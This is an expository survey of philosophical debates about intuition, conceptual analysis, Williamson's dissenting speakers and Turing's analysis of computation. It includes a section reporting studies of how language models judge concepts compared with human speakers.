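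Bealer applies these principles to themselves. They contain the words "justified", "simplest" and "evidence", which the natural sciences, in their simplest form, neither use nor have the means to define. The principles therefore do not belong to the natural sciences, so anyone who accepts them has to conclude that they are unjustified. An empiricist could look for a complicated physical or behavioural term to replace "justified". But she would need a reason to think that the new term had anything to do with justification, and her science does not include the definition that would connect them.

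A second argument is about where inquiry begins. Before an empiricist can build a theory, she has to judge what counts as an observation or a simple explanation. If these judgements are unreliable, her theory will be too, and she can't easily correct it, because she would use the same judgements to look for mistakes. If they are reliable, our judgements about what counts as evidence should be reliable as well, and in particular cases we do treat intuitions as evidence, as philosophers did when they rejected the justified true belief analysis of knowledge.

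An empiricist might answer that these starting judgements come from something other than intuition. Bealer thinks this misdescribes experience, but adds that the same dilemma arises for "pretheoretic judgements", whatever produces them. That makes his argument more robust but less useful to rationalists, because if it works for any reliable judgements that do not come from observation, it gives no reason to believe in a special mental state. Williamson can accept the argument, since he also relies on verdicts about imaginary cases but does not think it useful to call them rational intuitions.

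### Concepts and multigons

Bealer (1996) argues that intuitions count as evidence because they have a qualified but necessary tie to the truth, and that no other explanation works. He traces this tie to what it is to have a concept.

He imagines a woman who starts using a new word, "multigon", for closed figures with straight sides. Every figure she has called a multigon happens to have five or more sides, and she has never considered triangles or rectangles. One day she wonders whether they are multigons. Bealer holds that if she fully possesses the concept and thinks about the question in good conditions, triangles will seem to her to be multigons if the concept covers them, and will not if it requires at least five sides. If her intuitions were not connected to the truth in this way, that would show that she did not fully possess the concept.

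The guarantee allows for mistakes, since it is only that the intuitions of thinkers with good enough intelligence and attention would lead them to a *mostly* true theory. This leaves room for naive comprehension, but it makes the guarantee hard to use. A philosopher with a strong intuition about free will can't tell from its strength whether she fully possesses the concept or only partly grasps it. Bealer nevertheless uses his theory to defend the traditional ideas that philosophy does not depend on science to answer its central questions and that it has more authority than science on them.

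### Calibration

In *Reflections on reflective equilibrium*, Robert Cummins (1998) objects that nobody can check whether intuitions are accurate. In the procedure called reflective equilibrium, philosophers adjust theories to fit intuitions, and sometimes dismiss an intuition that conflicts with a good theory. Scientists treat theories and observations in much the same way. Cummins thinks the procedure gets its authority from this resemblance, so it has that authority only if intuitions are as trustworthy as observations.

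Scientists can calibrate their instruments. Irikefe's *The Calibration Challenge to Philosophical Intuitions* recounts Cummins's example of Galileo's telescope. Critics could ask whether the telescope had created the mountains Galileo saw on the Moon, and the right response was to point it at objects of known size and shape. To test intuitions about justice this way, we would need to know some facts about justice without relying on intuition. A complete theory of justice might provide them, but anyone with such a theory would no longer need the intuitions. Cummins suspects that philosophical intuitions come from unspoken theories that are probably inaccurate. Chudnoff's *What Intuitions Are Like* describes a more moderate sceptic, who might accept intuitions as evidence about our own implicit theories but not about numbers or freedom.

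Irikefe replies that Cummins's standard would also rule out eyesight. An eye specialist tests a patient by comparing the patient's answers with what the specialist sees on the chart. If someone else has tested the specialist's eyes, that person's eyes would need testing too, and eventually someone has to rely on eyes that nobody has tested. Checking sight against touch does not help, because touch would also need calibration.

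Bealer proposes less demanding tests. People reject tea leaves as evidence because one person's readings are inconsistent, other readers disagree, and the predictions fail. He thinks intuitions about concrete cases are roughly as consistent as observations, that other people often share them, and that experience hardly ever contradicts them. He explains the last point by saying that intuitions and observations are mostly about different things. But if that is why experience hardly ever contradicts intuitions, the third test is very easy to pass.

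Irikefe shows that Cummins demands too much, but this does not make all intuitions equally easy to check. Albert can test his formula by putting in numbers, whereas looking at more surfaces could show that BonJour's claim is false but never that it is necessarily true. As a compromise, Jonathan Weinberg and colleagues suggest testing a source where independent answers exist and extrapolating to cases where they don't. They doubt that philosophers can yet do this fruitfully for intuitions, but Irikefe argues that they can.

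### Access to abstract facts

In 1973 Paul Benacerraf raised a harder problem for rationalists. A person who knows about a tree has usually been affected by it, for instance by light reflected from its leaves. Numbers and sets, as philosophers usually understand them, have no location and affect nothing, so it is puzzling how anyone could know about them. Hartry Field later gave a version that does not assume that knowledge requires a causal connection. If mathematicians' beliefs about numbers are mostly true, there should be some explanation of why they match the facts. If none is possible even in principle, that is a reason to doubt the beliefs.

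The same problem arises for colours. Red surfaces affect our eyes, but the impossibility of a surface being both red and green all over does not.

Chudnoff answers that people can become aware of something general through a particular example. When Albert imagines filling in the dent in one concave shape, he seems to be aware of a way to turn any concave shape into a convex one with a shorter edge and a larger area. This describes how the awareness might feel, but Field asks why such experiences are accurate. Bealer answers that question more directly. On his theory, people fully possess a concept only if their intuitions about it tend to match the facts. Field could then ask how people come to fully possess such concepts when only concrete things have ever affected them.

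Like rationalists, Williamson holds that the difference between what is necessary and what is merely true does not depend on anyone's mind. So he too needs to explain why people's judgements of necessity would be correct on remote and abstract questions.

### Inclinations to believe

Williamson also offers a simpler account of intuitions. Chudnoff reports that when Williamson has an intuition, he finds nothing in his own mind except a belief or a conscious inclination to believe. On this view, a person who knows about Russell's paradox still feels inclined to accept naive comprehension but resists the inclination. Bealer's example shows that intuitions are not beliefs, but it does not rule out that they are inclinations to believe.

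A rationalist can reply that many inclinations to believe are not intuitions. A father may feel strongly inclined to believe that his son is innocent, even though this does not seem evident to him. Chudnoff rejects Williamson's view, but his theory does not depend on refuting it. He says that even if an intuition is an inclination to believe, it can come with an apparent awareness of what makes the proposition true, and that this awareness would justify the belief.

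Introspection is unlikely to settle the dispute, because the two philosophers report different things. The persistence of naive comprehension doesn't settle it either, because a mental shortcut of the kind Williamson blames for paradoxes would also keep producing the same answer after someone learned it was wrong.

### Evidence for a separate faculty

People could have intuitions without a distinct faculty that produces them, and such a faculty need not be special to philosophy. Bealer's examples are good evidence that people have intuitions. BonJour, Bealer and Chudnoff don't claim that the faculty is special to philosophy. Bealer's standard example of an intuition is a law of logic, that if P or Q is true then P and Q are not both false. Chudnoff relies on geometry and arithmetic, and *Intuition and Observation* traces the idea that mathematical axioms are self-evident back to Euclid and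 Descartes.

BonJour's argument from inference even supports the same-capacity claim. If every inference beyond observation needs rational insight, then detectives, chemists and the woman who sees the smoke all use it.

This faculty might still be distinct from other mental abilities. One way psychologists test for such a distinction is to look for a *dissociation*, in which people lose one ability and keep another. Rosemary Varley and her colleagues studied three men whose brain damage had severely impaired their grammar but who could still do basic arithmetic, including problems with brackets. This suggests that adults can calculate without using much of their grammatical ability. A comparable case for rational insight would be a patient who could still calculate and follow arguments but to whom nothing seemed necessarily true any more.

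A separate faculty might also develop at its own pace. In the 1970s Daniel Osherson and Ellen Markman hid a coloured chip in one hand and asked children about statements such as "Either the chip in my hand is yellow or it is not yellow". Many younger children thought they would have to see the chip to know whether the statement was true. Perhaps their capacity for insight had not yet developed, but they may equally have been too young to think about a sentence separately from what it describes. To choose between these explanations, researchers would need to find out whether the ability to recognise necessary truths develops separately from general skill with language and reasoning.

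Distinctive errors would be another sign. Bealer points out that psychologists' well-known studies of faulty reasoning did not try to test the reliability of intuitions, and that testing it would be difficult. The studies recorded people's answers, which may come from guesses or habits instead of intuitions.

In 1983 Hewitt Crane and Thomas Piantanida showed people a red stripe beside a green one, using equipment that tracked their eye movements to keep the image of the border fixed on the retina. The border faded, and some people reported that the whole area looked red and green at once. These reports suggest that people's inability to picture a surface that is red and green all over comes partly from how their visual system normally works. Someone who finds such a surface inconceivable cannot tell by reflection alone how much of her certainty comes from this. The reports do not refute BonJour's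 claim, which is about surfaces, because the stripes themselves were in different places.

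## Conceptual analysis and the sentence "Every vixen is a vixen"

A. J. Ayer had a less mysterious explanation than BonJour's of why nothing can have two colours all over. In *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936) he wrote that the claim records our decision to count a patch of a different colour as a different part of the object, and does not describe any actual thing. He thought all a priori truths were like this, and that people know them because they know how they use words. In Rudolf Carnap's more formal version, people adopt a language with explicit rules, and certain sentences hold in that language because of the rules alone. On this approach, philosophers do not need a faculty of insight.

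Few philosophers now accept all of that view. A convention explains why English speakers use "vixen" for female foxes, but female foxes would have been female whatever anyone called them. The surviving claim is that understanding a word may be enough to know certain things without further observation.

### What counts as water

Frank Jackson defends a modern form of this claim in *From Metaphysics to Ethics* (1998). A word such as "water" divides possible cases into those it covers and those it doesn't. Speakers can usually sort the cases one by one, even if they can't state the pattern they follow. An analyst describes cases, notes what speakers would say about each, and tries to state the pattern. Nimtz (2009), in *Conceptual Truth Defended*, also treats reasoning from scenarios as conceptual analysis and uses Gettier's argument as an example.

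Long before chemistry, people used "water" for the clear, drinkable liquid that falls as rain and fills lakes. Hilary Putnam imagined a distant planet where the liquid in the lakes looks and tastes the same but has a different chemical make-up, which he called XYZ. Most philosophers judge that this liquid is not water. But if chemists had found that the liquid in our own lakes had been XYZ all along, then water would have turned out to be XYZ. Jackson explains both verdicts by a pattern in how we use the word, which is that "water" applies to whatever stuff is actually the clear, drinkable liquid around us, and to that same stuff anywhere else. Speakers already knew this pattern before chemists found out which stuff it was.

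Jackson uses the pattern in a short argument:

1. H₂O covers most of the Earth.
2. H₂O is the stuff that plays the water role around us.
3. Water is the stuff that plays the water role around us.
4. Water covers most of the Earth.

Scientists supply lines 1 and 2, and line 3 is the analysis. Jackson thinks that anyone who says the world is entirely physical needs lines like the third. A complete physical description would not contain the words "water", "belief" or "pain", so something has to connect it with what people say using those words.

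*Symbol grounding in computational systems* (2025) also treats the results of Putnam and Saul Kripke about words like "water" and "gold" as discoveries about our linguistic intuitions. But it raises the awkward question of how much of the liquid in a lake has to be H₂O for "water" to refer to H₂O when someone points at the lake and says the word. Lake water is never pure, and line 3 doesn't give a figure. Speakers may not have a settled pattern for every case an analyst can describe.

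### Understanding and assent

Line 3 is supposed to be something a person can know by understanding it. Paul Boghossian has given the most careful account of how that could work. He keeps the old idea that grasping the meaning of some sentences is enough to *justify* believing them, but rejects the idea that some sentences are *true* purely because of their meaning, for roughly the reason about foxes given above.

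Boghossian's central example is the word "if". *Modus ponens* is the inference from "if A, then B" and "A" to "B". Suppose someone accepts that the match is off if it rains and that it is raining, but feels no tendency to conclude that the match is off. Boghossian would say that this person does not mean *if* by "if". On his view, being disposed to make the inference is part of having the concept, and a thinker cannot be at fault for making an inference she must be willing to make to have the thought at all.

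Williamson states the corresponding principle for sentences in a strong form and a weaker one:

- Necessarily, whoever understands the sentence assents to it.
- Necessarily, whoever understands the sentence has a disposition to assent to it.

*Is Understanding Epistemic in Nature?* calls the strong form a "do-or-die" explanation of a puzzling kind of knowledge. A person either accepts the sentence or fails to understand it.

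In 1960 Arthur Prior raised a difficulty for deriving justification from meaning in this way. He invented a connective, "tonk", with two rules. The first allows one to infer "A tonk B" from A, and the second allows one to infer B from "A tonk B". Starting from "grass is green", a user of "tonk" can conclude "grass is green tonk the Moon is made of cheese", and then that the Moon is made of cheese. If understanding "tonk" means following these rules, then it requires inferences that nobody is justified in making. Boghossian excludes "tonk" by limiting his claim to concepts that are not defective, but a thinker might then want to know how she can tell whether her own concepts are defective.

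### Peter and Stephen

In *The Philosophy of Philosophy* (2007), Williamson argues against the view that understanding some sentences requires assenting to them. He uses "Every vixen is a vixen" as his example because, if competent speakers had to assent to any sentence, they would have to assent to this one. He then describes two people who understand the sentence but do not assent to it.

Peter holds that "Every F is a G" is true only if there is at least one F. Traditional logic after Aristotle treats "every" in much the same way. After spending too much time on the internet, Peter has also come to believe that foxes have never existed and that the authorities faked all the evidence for them. He concludes that there are no vixens and that "Every vixen is a vixen" is therefore false.

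Stephen believes in foxes, and it is vagueness that worries him. Foxes evolved gradually, so some of their female ancestors were borderline cases of vixens. Stephen thinks that a sentence applying a vague word to a borderline case is neither true nor false. He uses a three-valued logic published by the logician S. C. Kleene, in which a sentence has the value 1 if it is true, 0 if it is false and ½ if it is neither. Writing |A| for the value of A, the rule for conditionals is:

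|if A, then B| = max(1 − |A|, |B|)

The value of "Every F is a G" is the lowest value that "if *x* is an F, then *x* is a G" has across all *x*. For an ordinary vixen, the conditional has the value max(1 − 1, 1) = 1, and for a teapot it has the value max(1 − 0, 0) = 1. For a borderline ancestor it has the value max(1 − ½, ½) = ½, so "Every vixen is a vixen" has the value ½. Stephen assents only to what he thinks is true, so he won't assent to the sentence, though he doesn't call it false.

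Williamson thinks both men are wrong, but he denies that they have misunderstood anything. They learned English in the normal way and have not forgotten it. Stephen knows what to expect if a farmer tells him that every vixen on the hill has cubs. Both men can explain their reasons in English, and other people can follow and dispute them. A teacher who wanted to change Peter's mind would show him evidence about foxes or an argument about logic rather than send him to a dictionary.

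These characters are fictional, but the logician Vann McGee is not. Before the American presidential election of 1980, polls had the Republican Ronald Reagan well ahead of the Democrat Jimmy Carter, with another Republican, John Anderson, a distant third. McGee asked his readers to consider this argument:

1. If a Republican wins, then if Reagan does not win, Anderson will.
2. A Republican will win.
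3. So if Reagan does not win, Anderson will.

Line 1 was certain, since there were only those two Republicans, and the polls gave good reason to believe line 2. But line 3 seemed wrong, because if Reagan lost, the winner would almost certainly be Carter. McGee concluded that modus ponens can fail when the second part of a conditional is itself a conditional. Most logicians disagree with him and look for a shift in meaning from one line to another. None of them would say that McGee, an authority on the logic of conditionals, doesn't understand "if". Williamson (2019), in *Armchair Philosophy*, makes the same point about mathematics, where dissenting logicians have understood every first principle and still doubted it.

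### Weaker links

If Peter and Stephen use "every" with a private meaning, as a defender could insist, then Peter isn't disagreeing with other people, even though he and they think he is. Interpreting other disputes in logic this way would turn many of them into misunderstandings. McGee's case is easier to accommodate. He still uses modus ponens on simple conditionals, so Boghossian can say that understanding "if" requires only that. But Williamson expects that someone could find theoretical reasons to doubt the simple cases too, and the literature on vagueness suggests he is right.

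A subtler reply is that Peter and Stephen do have the disposition to assent, but their theories stop it from showing, as packing stops a fragile glass from breaking. Linguists similarly distinguish competence from performance, since a speaker who gets lost in a long sentence still knows the grammar. Perhaps understanding requires only a spontaneous tendency to accept the simplest logical steps, even if reflection later overrides it. Williamson allows that the two men may once have had this tendency, but he thinks years of living with a theory could remove it. The defender would then have to say that they stopped understanding "every" when the last trace of the tendency disappeared, although nobody they spoke to would have noticed a difference.

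Some philosophers give up the claim that understanding requires accepting any particular sentence, but keep a looser tie between understanding and belief. To understand "vixen", for example, someone might have to get enough things right about vixens. This view is plausible, and Peter and Stephen are not counterexamples to it, because they agree with everyone else on nearly everything they say with "every". But it explains less, because if a speaker can understand a sentence and reject it, her understanding alone can't guarantee that the sentence is true.

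The remaining option is to separate justification from psychology. Understanding "Every vixen is a vixen" might give Peter a good reason to accept it, even though he ignores that reason. No story about a competent dissenter can refute this view, since people often ignore good reasons. But its defenders must still explain why understanding should be a reason for belief at all, and "tonk" shows that the explanation can't apply to every word. Appealing to definitions doesn't help because, as Williamson points out, defending a principle as true by definition merely moves the burden of proof from the word defined to the words that define it.

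Jackson relies on how speakers sort cases, so he doesn't need sentences that everyone who understands them must accept. But competent speakers disagree about cases too. According to *Expert or Esoteric?*, academics in other fields and laypeople attribute knowledge in some Gettier cases where philosophers do not. Biologists and historians presumably understand the word "know". Either understanding the word doesn't settle whether these are cases of knowledge, or philosophers have come to use it in their own way.

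### Anthropology of one's own circle

In *Philosophy or auto-anthropology?*, Daniel Dennett (2019) agrees with most of what Williamson says about armchair philosophy, which he compares to theoretical physics. He objects to philosophers who collect the intuitions they share with their colleagues, arrange them into axioms, and take the result to be the real nature of time or causation. He calls this "naïve naïve axiomatic auto-anthropology" because it studies a small group whose members are also the researchers.

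The repeated "naïve" marks a contrast with the computer scientist Patrick Hayes, who in 1978 tried to write down as axioms what ordinary people believe about liquids. Hayes knew that these beliefs were full of mistakes, and that they imply siphons are impossible. He thought the system was worth describing anyway, and Dennett agreed, because it helps to know what people assume before explaining how the world differs from it. Dennett even valued some of David Lewis's work on causation in this spirit, because it gave the computer scientist Judea Pearl "something to fix".

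Williamson answers that the charge depends on the word "intuition", which almost nobody defines. If an intuition is any judgement made without conscious reasoning, then "2 + 2 = 4" is one for most adults, and so is most of what people report seeing. Lewis used the word simply to mean our opinions, including scientific ones. Williamson adds that philosophers who work this way usually hope for well-supported beliefs rather than certainty. In his own account, a philosopher's evidence is everything people know, including relevant physics, so the tribe's opinions have no special authority.

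That answer protects Williamson better than it protects Jackson, who aims to make explicit a pattern that speakers share. But Jackson can accept much of the description. He has said he favours opinion polls about cases when they are necessary, and that a lecturer who tries out a Gettier story on a class is already doing some fieldwork. Line 3 of the water argument is supposed to be a fact about how English speakers use a word, and chemists supply the rest. Dennett's charge is damaging when a philosopher doesn't divide the work this way and treats what people would call "time" as a finding about time.

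Researchers can investigate how small the tribe is. Knobe (2019), in *Philosophical Intuitions Are Surprisingly Robust Across Demographic Differences*, cites 30 studies in which a pattern found in one group turned up in others. Language may matter more than demography. Mizumoto, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-linguistic disagreement as a conflict of semantic alignment norms in multilingual AI*, describe a person who has never skied but has learned about it from textbooks and videos. 19% of English speakers and 68% of Japanese speakers said this person knows how to ski. In another story, someone gains the ability to sing well by artificial means, without training. 79% of English speakers said this person knows how to sing well, but only 17% of Japanese speakers did, using the standard translation of "knows how". Philosophers have argued for decades, mostly in English, about whether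 knowing how to do something is a matter of knowing facts. If Mizumoto and colleagues are right that the English and Japanese phrases express different concepts, an analyst working in Japanese would start from different data.

### Language models as speakers

If conceptual analysis draws on linguistic competence, language models should have much of the ability it requires, because they learn from vast records of how people use words. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (2026) observes that this training gives computational form to a slogan associated with Ludwig Wittgenstein, that meaning is use, but also notes that theorists have found it hard to explain reference and truth in terms of use. A model might know when English speakers say "water" and still fail to refer to water because it has never had contact with any. Researchers can test whether models sort described cases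 as speakers do without settling that dispute.

Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2025), in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, studied judgments about when someone has broken a rule. In one story, a restaurant puts up a sign forbidding dogs to stop noisy pets from disturbing customers. A blind man who brings a quiet guide dog violates only the rule's wording, while a customer with a badly behaved monkey violates only its purpose. The study used four such rules with four cases each, and participants rated on a seven-point scale how far they agreed that the person broke the rule. The sample was 115 people and 240 runs each of four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus. To rule out memorization, half the participants and half the runs got stories written after the models' training data ended.

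Wording and purpose both affected the ratings of people and of every model, on old and new stories alike. Wording had a slightly smaller effect on the new stories, both for people and for all four models, although the researchers had expected the two sets to work the same way. Nobody had published that difference, so the models could not have copied it.

With four newer and smaller models, the researchers varied the instructions and reversed the rating scale. Correlations between the models' average ratings and people's were all at least 0.775, with a median of about 0.91 (1 would be a perfect match). These figures are less impressive than they look, because half the cases are easy ones in which wording and purpose support the same answer. Averages also hide disagreement. In the original experiment, people's ratings of a given case had a standard deviation of 1.16 points, compared with about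 0.6 for repeated runs of GPT-4o or Claude 3 Opus, so one model's ratings are more like those of a single consistent speaker than those of a community.

Another experiment tested whether models ignore an irrelevant time limit. People who have only four seconds to answer rely more on a rule's purpose than people who must wait fifteen. A model told that it has four seconds computes its one-word answer exactly as before, so the time limit should make no difference. It did not affect GPT-4o or a version of Llama, but it affected the other six models. Two of the newer ones, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Gemini 3 Flash, shifted just as people do. Nunes and colleagues concede that this looks like memorisation, though the effect was much less stable than the effects of wording and purpose.

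In the August 2026 version of the paper, the researchers also varied how much five recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, could reason before answering. Extra reasoning helps models a great deal in mathematics, but here it made no detectable difference for most of them. Claude Sonnet 5 relied somewhat less on the wording when it reasoned for longer. The researchers take the general lack of effect as a sign of fluency, since a person who has mastered a concept doesn't need to work out how to apply it. The experiment had no answer key for the hard cases, so it could not test whether those verdicts should have changed.

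Other results are less favourable. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) recounts a study in which GPT-3.5's moral ratings correlated with people's at 0.95, but finds that agreement drops when changing a few words alters a scenario's meaning, a change that a competent speaker should notice. In 2024, Mizumoto and colleagues put the skiing and singing stories to four chatbots in both languages, and repeated each question five times, or ten if the answers varied. The table gives the share of "yes" answers.

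| | Skiing, English | Skiing, Japanese | Singing, English | Singing, Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 19% | 68% | 79% | 17% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 0/5 | 0/5 | 0/5 | 0/5 |
| Claude 3 | 0/5 | 0/5 | 0/5 | 0/5 |
| Copilot | 0/5 | 5/5 | 5/5 | 0/5 |
| Gemini | 0/5 | 5/10 | 0/5 | 5/5 |

Only Copilot's answer matched that of most speakers in both languages, and on a similar story about swimming, its answer in Japanese did not. Copilot and ChatGPT-4o were built on the same model, so their different answers must come from changes Microsoft and OpenAI made afterwards. The systems are now old and the samples tiny, but a chatbot's answer about what "know how" covers may reflect its developer's later adjustments as well as the usage it learned from.

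The rule experiments are good evidence that models can apply a familiar concept to new cases much as people do, which is a large part of what Jackson asks of an analyst. An analyst also has to invent the cases and state the pattern. *The Counterexample Game* (Drucker and Mahowald, 2026) tested models on these tasks using 20 concepts. One copy of a model looked for counterexamples to a definition and another repaired the definition, over thousands of rounds. Expert judges rejected many of the counterexamples as invalid, so skill at classifying cases does not seem to guarantee skill at finding counterexamples.

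### Clarifying and theorising

Wittgenstein thought that philosophical problems arise when language misleads us, and that philosophers should clear up the confusion without proposing theories. If he was right, there is a case that language models are already close to the best human philosophers. They are good at pointing out that a word has changed its meaning partway through an argument, or that a question assumes something doubtful. People use them for this every day, and developers have commercial reasons to keep improving this ability. A model could easily separate deciding unwillingly from not deciding at all, as Gilbert does with "voluntary" in the argument about coerced agreements.

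On Williamson's view, philosophers do much more than analyze concepts. In *Armchair Philosophy* he argues that, like scientists, they choose the theory that best explains many separate facts from a few simple principles. He quotes Bertrand Russell, who concluded in 1907 that we believe the basic principles of mathematics because we can see that their consequences are true, not the other way round. Philosophers also build simplified models, such as logicians' mathematical models of what people know about one another's knowledge, which computer scientists and economists now use. Nobody could have built these models just by studying how people ordinarily use "know", and fluency in a language doesn't help philosophers decide whether to accept a simpler theory that has a few implausible consequences.

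A follower of Wittgenstein can reply that the confusion starts with such theories, though that is hard to maintain about models that have proved useful in other fields. The dispute over coerced promises raises a different problem for the view that philosophical skill is skill with words. Gilbert, Shiffrin and Saprai are fluent in English and spot ambiguities as part of their work, but they disagree about what the victim owes the robber.

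## Turing's analysis of computation

Philosophers have argued about promises for centuries without agreeing. In the 1930s logicians faced a question that looks similar in form, what it is to calculate by following rules, and within a few years most of them accepted the same answer.

Long multiplication is a familiar example of calculating by rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) describes such calculation as using an *effective method*, a finite list of exact instructions that, if followed without error, produces the result in a finite number of steps. A person can carry it out with pencil and paper, and needs no insight or ingenuity. The last condition is unclear because the definition doesn't specify what counts as insight.

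The vagueness of the word "method" often doesn't matter. Someone who claims to have a method for adding fractions can write it down and let others try it. Showing that *no* method exists for some task is much harder, because the claim covers every possible method, including those nobody has thought of. In 1928 David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann wanted a method for deciding whether any given formula in the standard logic of "and", "not", "every" and "some" is provable. They called this the main problem of mathematical logic and expected that such a method existed. If they were wrong, nobody could prove it until "method" had a precise meaning. Alan Turing later compared "systematic method" with "vegetable", a word people understand well enough in most cases, though they may be unsure whether it covers rhubarb or tomatoes.

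### A clerk with squared paper

When Turing wrote *On Computable Numbers* (1936), a "computer" was a person who did calculations, often as a job. Turing asked what such a person could do when computing a number. He imagined a clerk writing symbols on paper divided into squares, like a child's arithmetic book. He thought the page's second dimension was convenient but inessential, so he replaced the page with a single strip of squares, the tape. He then argued for several limits on the clerk.

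The clerk uses only finitely many symbols, because if there were infinitely many, some would differ by arbitrarily little. Turing makes this exact in a footnote, where he measures the difference between two symbols by how much ink must be moved, and how far, to turn one into the other. The limit is not a serious restriction, because the clerk can use sequences of symbols, as people do when they write large numbers.

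The clerk can also take in only a limited number of squares at once. Turing's evidence is that nobody can tell at a glance whether 9999999999999999 and 999999999999999 are the same number. When she looks elsewhere, the new squares must lie within a fixed distance of those she was just looking at. Finding a marked place, as when a mathematician refers back to a numbered theorem, takes many small steps rather than one jump. A reader looking for Theorem 157767733443477 would have to compare the numbers figure by figure, perhaps ticking the figures off in pencil.

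What the clerk does next depends on the symbols she sees and on her "state of mind", such as remembering to carry a one. Turing assumed that only finitely many states of mind matter, because if there were infinitely many, some would be so alike that she would confuse them. She can also always write something down instead of keeping it in mind. He split her work into steps so simple that it is hard to imagine dividing them further. In each step she changes one symbol or moves her gaze, and her state of mind may change too.

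Given these limits, a finite table can describe everything the clerk does, and a machine can follow the table. For example, two lines are enough to add one to a number in binary notation, starting from its right-hand digit:

| State | Symbol seen | Symbol written | Move | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry | 1 | 0 | Left | Carry |
| Carry | 0 or blank | 1 | None | Stop |

If the tape holds 1011 (eleven), the machine changes the last two 1s to 0s and the 0 before them to 1, which leaves 1100 (twelve). A *Turing machine* is a device that reads one square at a time and follows such a table. The clerk can see several squares at once, but the machine can do the same work by reading them one at a time. *Turing's thesis* is that a Turing machine can calculate whatever a person can calculate by an effective method.

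Turing gave a second version of the argument that does not rely on states of mind, which a sceptic might suspect are richer than anything in a machine. The clerk can always stop, forget her work and resume it later, provided she has left herself a note. If she does only one step at each sitting, each note must tell her how to carry out that step and write the next note. The note and the tape together then determine how the work continues, whatever else is in her mind.

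### Why Gödel rejected Church's definition

Alonzo Church had published a different answer a few months earlier, in *An Unsolvable Problem of Elementary Number Theory*. He proposed identifying calculability by rule with either of two mathematical notions, recursiveness and lambda-definability. Roughly, a function is recursive if each of its values follows from a set of equations, and lambda-definable if a certain process of repeated substitution yields its values. Church and his student Stephen Kleene proved that the two notions cover the same functions of positive integers, and Turing soon proved that his own notion covers them too.

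Even so, the logician Kurt Gödel told Church that lambda-definability was "thoroughly unsatisfactory" as a definition, and he seems to have accepted Church's thesis only after seeing Turing's work. Since the definitions pick out the same functions, Gödel must have been persuaded by Turing's reasons for his definition. Logicians had grounds for caution because in the 1920s it had seemed as if a smaller class, the *primitive recursive* functions, might include every calculable function, until Ackermann described a function outside the class that people can calculate by rule.

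Church argued that calculating a value by rule means deriving it step by step in some system of logic, and that if every step is recursive, the whole function is recursive. Wilfried Sieg, a philosopher of mathematics, calls the assumption that the steps are recursive a "stumbling block", because Church gives no argument for it. The logician Robin Gandy noted that mathematicians might one day find a new kind of rule whose steps are not recursive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computability and the Church-Turing Thesis* finds nothing circular in Church's argument and quotes his reply to a logician called Pepis, who thought there must be calculable functions that are not recursive. Church said that discovering one would mean discovering "an utterly new principle of logic". That would be surprising, but it isn't obviously impossible.

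Turing's argument starts from the person doing the calculation, so it doesn't depend on which systems of logic people know. A clerk applying a newly invented rule will still have to use symbols she can tell apart and work on a few squares at a time. Gödel called the analysis correct "beyond any doubt" and said that people had not clearly perceived the concept of a mechanical procedure before Turing.

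Gödel nevertheless objected to the analysis in 1972, arguing that the mind "is not static, but constantly developing", so the number of its distinct states might grow without limit. Cassou-Noguès (2008) explains that Gödel had read Turing as analysing mechanical procedures, whose rules ignore what the symbols mean, whereas Turing had meant to define finite procedures. Gödel could therefore accept the account of mechanical procedures and still deny that it covers everything a mind can do in finitely many steps.

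### The abilities Turing used

The first part of Turing's argument relies on people's familiarity with an ordinary task, so readers can test the claim about the rows of nines on themselves. The second part idealises the clerk. As *Effective Computation by Human and Machine* points out, she has as much time and memory space as she needs and never makes a mistake. No real clerk is like this, but physicists similarly ignore friction when it would only complicate the problem. The third part uses mathematical proof to show that different definitions are equivalent.

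Other definitions of computability, proposed independently, agree with Turing's, which is further evidence that his is correct. But the logician Georg Kreisel asked what rules out a systematic error, since proving several definitions equivalent leaves open whether they are all right or all wrong. Agreement among people has the same weakness, because they may share a faulty mental shortcut.

Turing admitted that any argument for his thesis must fundamentally be an appeal to intuition, and so "rather unsatisfactory mathematically". In 1954 he said that a closely related claim was "something between a theorem and a definition", and that propaganda was more appropriate for it than proof. Saul Kripke thinks that a proof is possible. He treats a calculation as a deduction from its instructions, and derives the thesis from a theorem about logic. But he has to assume that people can express every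 step of a mathematical argument in the logic the theorem covers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that Turing might have said that this assumption also rests on intuition.

Turing need not have meant a special mental state by "intuition". His readers only have to recognise which features of calculating matter and which, like the clerk's breathing, do not. Gödel's talk of perceiving a concept is closer to BonJour's rational insight. Even if Gödel was right, mathematicians would be using this insight when they define computation, so it would not be exclusive to philosophy. The case therefore supports the same-capacity claim on either reading.

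Turing was a mathematician answering a mathematical question, and his theorems are mathematics. But his argument about the clerk is mostly a description of an imagined person that readers have to find convincing. The argument also had an advantage that many philosophical arguments lack, because a dissenter could refute it by producing a method that a person can follow but no Turing machine can carry out. Nobody has produced one that logicians accept, and this is a kind of feedback. A theory of coerced promises has no comparable test, since philosophers disagree about the cases that would have to serve as counterexamples.

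### Quine and the web of belief

Church presented his proposal as a definition. The logician Emil Post called it a working hypothesis, and complained that disguising it as a definition "blinds us to the need of its continual verification". On the older view of Ayer and Carnap, Church or Post had to be wrong, because a sentence is either true by virtue of its meaning or must be tested against the facts.

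W. V. Quine denied that there is a sharp line between analytic and synthetic truths. In "Two Dogmas of Empiricism" (1951), he argued that attempts to define "analytic" are circular. The usual definition appeals to synonyms, but philosophers' explanations of what makes two words synonyms rely on ideas such as necessity, which they had hoped to explain by analyticity.

Quine's second argument is about testing. When a prediction fails, a scientist can give up the hypothesis, but she can also blame the instrument or a background assumption. Quine concluded that we test beliefs against experience as a group. He pictured them as a web that touches experience only at its edges, with reports of observation near the edge and logic near the centre. People are very reluctant to revise beliefs near the centre, but they could, and Quine mentioned proposals to change a law of logic to simplify quantum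 mechanics.

H. P. Grice and P. F. Strawson replied to Quine in 1956 that people apply the analytic-synthetic distinction too consistently for it to be empty. If someone says that a three-year-old understands Russell's theory of types, we don't believe him. If he says that a three-year-old is an adult, we don't know what he means. This is good evidence that the two remarks differ in some way. Quine could accept that they differ in degree, but that would still not give philosophers a separate class of truths to study.

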